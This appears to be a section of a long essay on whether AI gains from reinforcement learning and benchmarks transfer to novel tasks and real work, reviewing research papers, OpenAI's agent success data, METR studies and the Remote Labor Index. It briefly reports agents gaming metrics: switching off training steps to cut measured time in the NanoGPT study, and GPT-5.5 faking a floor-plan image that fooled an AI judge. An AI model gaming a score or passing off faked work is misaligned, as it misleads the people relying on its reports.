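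With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 of the hardest questions in a school mathematics test, and for 24 of them at least one of its solutions used sound reasoning.

Imitation did better on this measure. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. This doesn't contradict Chu's results, because a model can learn new methods from a stronger one and still apply them too rigidly. Developers of the strongest models can't rely on this approach, since there is no stronger model for theirs to imitate.

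Users benefit from reliability whatever its source, but the source matters to forecasters because making existing abilities more reliable can raise scores only so far. If reinforcement learning only brought out what the base model could already do, scores in this example would stop at about 69%, and further progress would have to come from better base models. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result.

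### Replies to the many-attempts test

Other researchers soon found cases in which reinforcement learning did add abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of programming puzzles that a model with 4 billion parameters never solved in 128 attempts per puzzle. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 such puzzles, the model solved all 100 test puzzles. If it had made 128 attempts at each test puzzle before training, it had failed all 12,800, so its original success rate was very probably below 0.03%. This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never add abilities that the base model lacks. But it doesn't show that the new skill transfers, because the model had trained on the same family of puzzles.

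Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one model. Mathematics training reduced the number of competition problems it could solve given many attempts, but on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. They also compared 16 solutions per question from before and after training. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Some of these methods may not be new, because a method the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 44% of the time.

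*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings. Models that already had the component skills learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and versions without reinforcement learning did not match their performance even with 512 attempts. In models whose component skills were weak, reinforcement learning only raised the probability of solutions they could already produce.

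In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised either separate skills, such as inserting a number into a list, or tasks that combined several skills. Models that practised only the separate skills did not learn to combine them. This is a reason to doubt that a model will manage an unusual mixture of common tasks just because it has practised each one.

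Models that have practised some combinations can extend them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models to reach a target number from a few given numbers. The models then solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of steps not seen in training, though certain lopsided arrangements remained difficult. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also found that training on chains of reasoning of one length helped with longer ones, up to a limit. The training required grew roughly as length to the power of 1.7, so chains twice as long needed about 3.2 times as much.

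### Models whose training data is fully known

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data Qwen or Llama was pretrained on, so a task that looks new may not be. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

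In one experiment, the training data contained three of the four possible pairs of operations on strings of letters. Models got every answer right on those three pairs but only 0.01% right on the missing pair, which was moving the first letter twice. On that pair, they wrote the correct intermediate steps and then a wrong answer. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

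The models learned the new kind of task quickly when only about 15 in every 100,000 training examples showed it. If large models behave the same way, developers can close such gaps with a few examples, which supports the expectation that they will extend AI to one field after another. But this approach doesn't help with situations that have not yet produced any examples.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on how much errors can increase on new data. Leaving out a term for the size of the sample, it says

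test error ≤ training error + 2 × *B* × Δ

*B* is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ measures how far the test data differs from the training data, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. For a pair of operations that never appeared in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2 × *B*, which is higher than any error that can occur. The theorem is therefore consistent with complete failure on new tasks but doesn't imply it, and the evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

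Those experiments are also an extreme case. Training on only three pairs of operations does little to make a model learn a general rule, whereas large language models are trained on millions of ways to combine instructions. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns when they further trained two ordinary models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter tasks, but the tasks were just as artificial.

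### Training in many environments

More varied training might produce more general skills. Researchers training AI agents, which act over many steps, vary the *environment* in which the agent practises, such as a simulated shop, house or search tool.

Training agents in a single environment has mixed effects on their performance in others. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents usually improved in environments they had not trained in, but much less than in the one they had, and that they sometimes got worse. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that success in unfamiliar environments often fell. Differences in the environments and starting models probably explain some of the disagreement.

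*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One trained on 25,000 real programming contest problems, and the other on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, which included working out a program's inputs or the program itself. The second copy did better on mathematics, which neither set of problems covered, despite training on fewer problems. But the two sets differed in the source of their problems as well as the number of environments, so the variety of environments may not explain the whole difference.

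*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to expand training: more practice at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new worlds with different rules. It argues that only training in worlds with different rules prepares an agent for a change of rules. If so, a developer could add many more tasks under the same rules without making its agents much better in novel situations.

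### Tasks that no program can check

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured transfer from checkable problems to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on 5,000 prompts each. One copy received rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. Another answered ordinary chat requests and received scores from a *reward model*, a separate AI model trained on human preferences.

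| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training produced 45% of the gain that chat training achieved on AlpacaEval and 71% of the gain on Arena-Hard, which is substantial transfer to conversation tasks without automatic checks. More training on checkable questions did not close the remaining gap. A model trained on 46 times as many of these questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

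More surprisingly, chat training improved mathematics and programming scores about as much as mathematics training did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. Most of that gain came within the first 1,000 chat prompts. The most likely explanation is that the base model already had the skills and almost any sensible training brought them out, which agrees with Yue's results. Such a gain can happen only once per base model, so a forecaster shouldn't expect each further round of training to transfer as much.

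Another AI model produced the conversation scores by comparing replies. A second judge gave much lower scores but the same ranking. Such judges give higher scores to replies that people tend to prefer, but a plan to reorganise a hospital can read well and still fail. Yin and colleagues tested only single replies, so their results don't cover long projects either.

Developers can also make open-ended tasks easier to check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns them into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Someone still has to decide which choice is right, so this works best where good judgements already exist.

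### From small models to leading ones

Cheng and colleagues tested forecasting on a small scale. They fitted curves to scores from the first 200 steps of training, then trained to step 350 to check the predictions. The predictions were good in mathematics but less reliable in programming and planning. A curve that keeps rising suited the model trained only on mathematics, while one that levels off suited the model that had also trained on programming. Even over less than a doubling of computing power, a good fit in one domain was a poor predictor of the fit in others.

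There is little evidence on whether transfer grows with model size. When Yin and colleagues repeated their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the gains from mathematics training on the two conversation tests were 43% and 59% of those from chat training, slightly less than in the original experiment. Zhao's models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and failed in much the same way at every size. Both studies used models far smaller than leading systems.

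Larger models could transfer more because they have more component skills to combine. Leading developers also train on a much wider range of tasks and for far longer than Yin, whose runs with the smaller model took about three hours on eight processors. However, *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, attributes the strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science to the large share of pretraining data that these subjects make up. Models of any size lack that advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

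A small model's success at learning something new is better evidence about leading systems than a small model's failure, because a larger model may succeed where a smaller one fails. The measured amounts of transfer are the results least likely to apply to leading systems, since they differed even between two models of similar size. A developer could measure transfer in a leading system by excluding one field from all training after pretraining, for several generations of models, and publishing the scores in that field alongside those in mathematics. This would be expensive, because the developer would have to leave a possible product unimproved or train a second copy of each model.

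## Evidence from AI systems in real work

Companies use their strongest models for real work, so records of that work avoid the main weakness of experiments on small models. The records also include tasks that no benchmark designer would have thought of. If progress on tests does not carry over to other work, that should eventually show up in these records.

### What a job adds to a test

The designer of a test chooses the task, supplies what the solver needs and prepares a way to mark the answer. Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

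A researcher might ask an AI agent to find out why last night's training run was slow, but not think to mention that a colleague had changed the data format. The agent could then spend hours examining the wrong part of the system and, after finding the cause, restart the run while another team was using it. A capable engineer in his first week could make both mistakes, so neither shows that the agent can't handle unfamiliar rules.

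An AI system can fail at a work task for at least four reasons: the task is new to it, it lacks information that insiders have, it succeeds only on some attempts, or it lacks a tool, such as a drawing program. A software update can supply a missing tool within weeks, but an inability to handle new tasks might last until someone invents a new training method. Workplace records rarely show why a system failed, because nobody controls the conditions. Tasks, tools and users change from month to month, and companies choose which results to publish.

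### OpenAI's record of research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) is the most detailed record so far. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code, run experiments and answer technical questions, and by October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. The paper estimates how often the agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

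Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same data that were reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
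| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

(Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories and may include some of the narrower ones.)

The bottom row counts against the simplest version of the coverage argument. Developers train models more heavily on programming than on almost anything else, and a computer can run this code to test it. Yet agents failed at this work three times out of four, probably in part because OpenAI's software is large and private, so an agent has to learn how it fits together before changing anything. Monitoring a run may also be a much shorter job than writing the code that serves a model to millions of people.

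OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company estimated success up to July. An AI agent classified the outcomes of researchers' sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. The November report revised the method, so its series is not an exact continuation of the September one.

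Leaving out uncertain cases can distort a success rate considerably. If agents succeed at 37 tasks in 100, fail at 43, and the results of the other 20 are unclear, the published rate is 37 out of 80, or 46%. The true rate could be anything from 37% to 57%. The uncertain tasks are probably the ones whose results are hardest to check, and forecasters know least about those tasks.

More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful in the September data involved at least one human intervention. An agent that finishes a task with help is useful, but it hasn't shown that it could do the work alone.

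By August, researchers were also giving agents more high-level and longer work than in January. In November, OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise in success might reflect which tasks researchers chose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports. A change in the mix of tasks could raise or lower the average success rate even if the model stayed the same. If half of all requests are for monitoring and half for inference code, the rates in the table give an average of 52%. If researchers grow more ambitious and ask for code 70% of the time, the average falls to 41%. If they learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the average rises.

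Researchers value the agents more than these rates might suggest. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. Someone who can quickly spot a bad result loses little when an agent fails, and can run four others at the same time. A firm that sends out invoices can't tolerate errors as easily. Such polls are also weak evidence of actual speed. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal votes that their newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, and Infobae reports that METR gave those answers very little weight.

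OpenAI's researchers also credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent, and one said that Codex had identified key insights. These are recollections by a few employees, but they concern coming up with new ideas, the part of research where remembered solutions help least. The change is a reason to keep asking where the ideas come from, but two models are far too few to establish a trend.

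### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam compares such records with benchmark predictions in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon roughly doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capability index, so a forecaster can estimate a new model's horizon from its index score without running METR's tasks.

Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons converted from index scores are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

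A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant while horizons doubled every four months, horizons on real work would reach today's benchmark level in 20 months. Naam notes that exponential growth quickly overcomes large factors, but his more serious argument is that the gap is growing.

Both of Naam's series use an 80% success rate, but they count hours differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know its systems. On the repairs that Kwa and colleagues studied, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project. If OpenAI's tasks resemble those repairs, this difference explains most of the 33-fold gap and leaves a factor of between two and seven. Naam acknowledges the difference and estimates it at up to tenfold.

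The conversion itself adds uncertainty. The longest horizon in METR's 80% chart in early 2026 was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's October models were newer and presumably better, but the difference between four hours and nine comes from extending a relation between two scores, without timing any model on nine-hour tasks.

An 80% horizon also falls sharply when tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15 of every 100 requests are so vague or faulty that no one could carry them out, an agent must complete 80 of the remaining 85 to succeed on 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. For a system with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, this alone would cut the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about 10. METR removes faulty tasks from its collection, but busy researchers often send vague requests.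 Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and he says his conclusions hardly depend on the size of that correction.

### Whether the gap grew during 2026

Naam's choice of success rate affects the trend even more than the level. METR's S-shaped curve can convert OpenAI's success rates for March and October into approximate horizons. The calculation below assumes that each task lasts 2.8 hours in one group and 5.7 hours in the other, the geometric midpoints of the groups' ranges.

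| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

The same four published numbers give a doubling time of five months for the 50% horizon and more than a year and a half for the 80% horizon. The two differ because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length and moved the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon.

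According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*, OpenAI's own version of the capability index had been rising by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If horizons double with every five points, they should have grown about 3.8-fold between March and October. Horizons on real work fell short of that growth by a factor of 1.4 at a 50% success rate and 2.9 at 80%. The gap appears to be growing at both success rates, but a modest change in the tasks could explain the smaller shortfall.

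The difference in doubling time greatly affects a forecast. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take about two years at five months each or almost eight years at 19 months each.

The 80% figure is also very sensitive to small changes in the data, because it comes from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculation would give an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, twice as long despite the worse performance. Naam's estimate should be steadier because he used OpenAI's monthly results by task length, which include shorter tasks. It still covers only a few months, during which both the tasks and the users' habits were changing.

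In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on a 50% success rate does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. He has good reason to prefer a higher rate, because somebody who wants to delegate work without checking it needs 80% or much more. If models keep reaching harder tasks without becoming dependable on the easy ones, the 50% trend could continue for years while the amount of work people can safely hand over grows slowly. This gap between occasional and dependable success could grow even on familiar tasks.

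OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by saving a few hundred requests from one month, together with the files the agents had at the time, and giving both to each later model. That would hold the tasks constant, as long as nobody trained the models on them.

A 33-fold gap is within the range METR already expects between kinds of work. The AI Futures Project also allows for a gap when it sets its required horizon, and Naam credits its forecasters with saying so. Both answers address the size of the gap but don't explain why it would grow, if it is growing.

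Zvi Mowshowitz draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the evidence of the same month. He takes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed to mean that AI research is running several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He and Naam are partly talking about different things, since Naam's figures measure what an agent finishes by itself. Agents that need constant supervision can still help a company improve its models much faster, and Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions. A forecast of research speed can therefore be right even if a forecast of autonomous work is wrong by years.

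OpenAI's data provides little evidence about novelty, because most of the tasks were everyday work at an AI company, in the field that AI developers know best. If agents' horizons are short even on these tasks, missing context and unreliability are enough to explain it.

### Research questions with unpublished answers

A July 2026 study came closer to testing unfamiliar work. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. Kirgis's group then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing to answer those questions in a paper. No model could have read the answers, and the original researchers, who had spent months on the same problems, judged the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the group's own summary in AI as Normal Technology, reports that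 the original researchers unambiguously rejected both of the agents' papers.

The agents sometimes proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped those directions after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had abandoned their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. Their own AI reviewing tools raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing results.

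Other failures had more to do with management than with ideas. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They also ignored a strict limit on the length of the paper. Training on ordinary tests gives a model little practice at managing resources and limits. Few of METR's tasks require efficient use of a limited resource, according to METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones (quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*).

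The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach to the question. The sample is also tiny. The researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will rapidly take over research, and they invited collaborators with other views, who still disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had only stuck to an early plan. Better software for planning and budgeting might fix the second problem without changing the model.

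The study took only one measurement per question, so it can't show whether the gap is constant or growing. It does make novelty alone a less plausible explanation. The agents could come up with a promising approach to a question whose answer they had never seen, but they failed to pursue it. Several of their mistakes would have damaged a routine project just as badly.

Kirgis and colleagues also explain why one weak step can hold back a whole project. If agents do half of the work a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the project still takes 50.5% of the original time. So a company may see great progress on most of its tasks but finish projects only about twice as fast.

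METR has begun to measure the weak steps separately. Its capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

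Designing a useful test requires an idea of what nobody has measured properly yet, so this task is less routine than most of what OpenAI's agents do. The result shows a large gap in November 2026, but not whether it is widening or narrowing. If METR repeats the exercise with later models and the same kind of judges, the second result will be better evidence of the trend than the first.

### What happens when agents spend more

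A different METR study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR compared the cost of further progress by people and by AI agents. METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

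METR then gave each agent an already fast version to improve and up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR defines the *expenditure horizon* as the amount of spending at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that amount, the agent is cheaper. Estimates of the horizon ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest.

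Human review made the agents' work look better in some ways and worse in others. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, which is a good rate for code from an outsider. He admired one low-level improvement by GPT-5.5 but thought most of the others were adjustments to existing settings. The agents also tried shortcuts, such as switching off parts of the training just before the finish, that improved the measured time but would have been useless in practice. A program that recorded only the time could have counted these as progress.

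The newer models did better than the older ones, but results this close to zero can't establish a rate of growth, and METR did not include the stronger models that appeared later in the summer. The agents also started after the easy improvements had been made. If METR's figure for people partly reflects those earlier, easier steps, the comparison understates how well the agents did relative to people.

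Novelty is again only part of the explanation, because the contest has fixed rules, a public history and a clear measure of success, and language-model training is well documented. The agents lacked a way to use more money to get better ideas. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which suggests that persistence and choosing experiments well mattered more than any one piece of code.

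### Paid freelance work and a shop

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on work outside the AI industry. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs collected 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The projects include floor plans, jewellery designs, animations and data analysis. Human reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's and count the project as automated only if the AI's work is at least as good.

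When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The reviewers could test it on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if it had failed all the others, its score would have been 14.6%.

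The rise in the score from 2.5% to 16.1% is the best evidence here against a growing gap. If time horizons doubled every four months, they doubled twice in that period. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, two doublings would have raised a success rate of 2.5% to only about 8%. The comparison is rough because nobody has measured the slope for freelance work, but only a much smaller rise would suggest that these projects were falling further behind. The index's new leader also scored twice as high as the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, so a single model accounts for much of the increase.

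Some of that increase may have come from tools. The testers let agents operate graphical programs directly, and many projects require such programs. Developers can train agents to use professional software once they decide to, which they can't do for unfamiliar rules. Drawing a floor plan is also routine work for an architect. The index is therefore good evidence that progress extends beyond mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence about situations for which no one has any examples.

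The same project shows why human reviewers are still necessary. When an AI judge marked the work, it gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its human score and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture while its three-dimensional model remained faulty. A judge could notice the faults only by opening the model in the right program and inspecting it. The AI judge did rank the systems correctly, so it could still help a developer choose between two models. OpenAI's research figures also come from an AI classifier, although it judges a different kind of work and has other evidence available. If such judges become more lenient as work becomes more polished, their scores will show progress that customers don't see.

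Running a business adds customers, suppliers and lasting consequences. AISI describes Project Vend, in which Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine and the model did not make a profit. AISI also mentions AI Village, where teams of agents take on challenges such as raising money for charity, and says that experiments like these have tended to reveal surprising weaknesses. A small shop is a familiar kind of business that people have written about at length, so the failure to make a profit is better evidence of how well the model keeps many simple things in order over weeks than of how well it adapts to the unknown. One such trial can't show whether the gap is changing, because the outcome depends on prices, customers and chance as well as skill.

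### Looking for the effect of novelty

None of these studies varied novelty while holding everything else constant. In *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an analyst on the forum LessWrong tried to separate the effect of novelty afterwards, using METR's tasks. Much as METR did in its analysis of messy tasks, the analyst compared actual success rates with those predicted from task length. The analyst averaged the differences over four models from late 2025 and early 2026, then looked for task features that would explain them, including closeness to the training distribution and whether a model could easily check its exact score.

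The analyst called the first results unpromising. If success depended strongly on how close a task was to the training data, even a crude rating of that closeness should have helped predict which tasks were hard for the models. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems, so they may not differ enough in novelty for the effect to appear. The ratings are also guesses, because only the developers know what their models were trained on.
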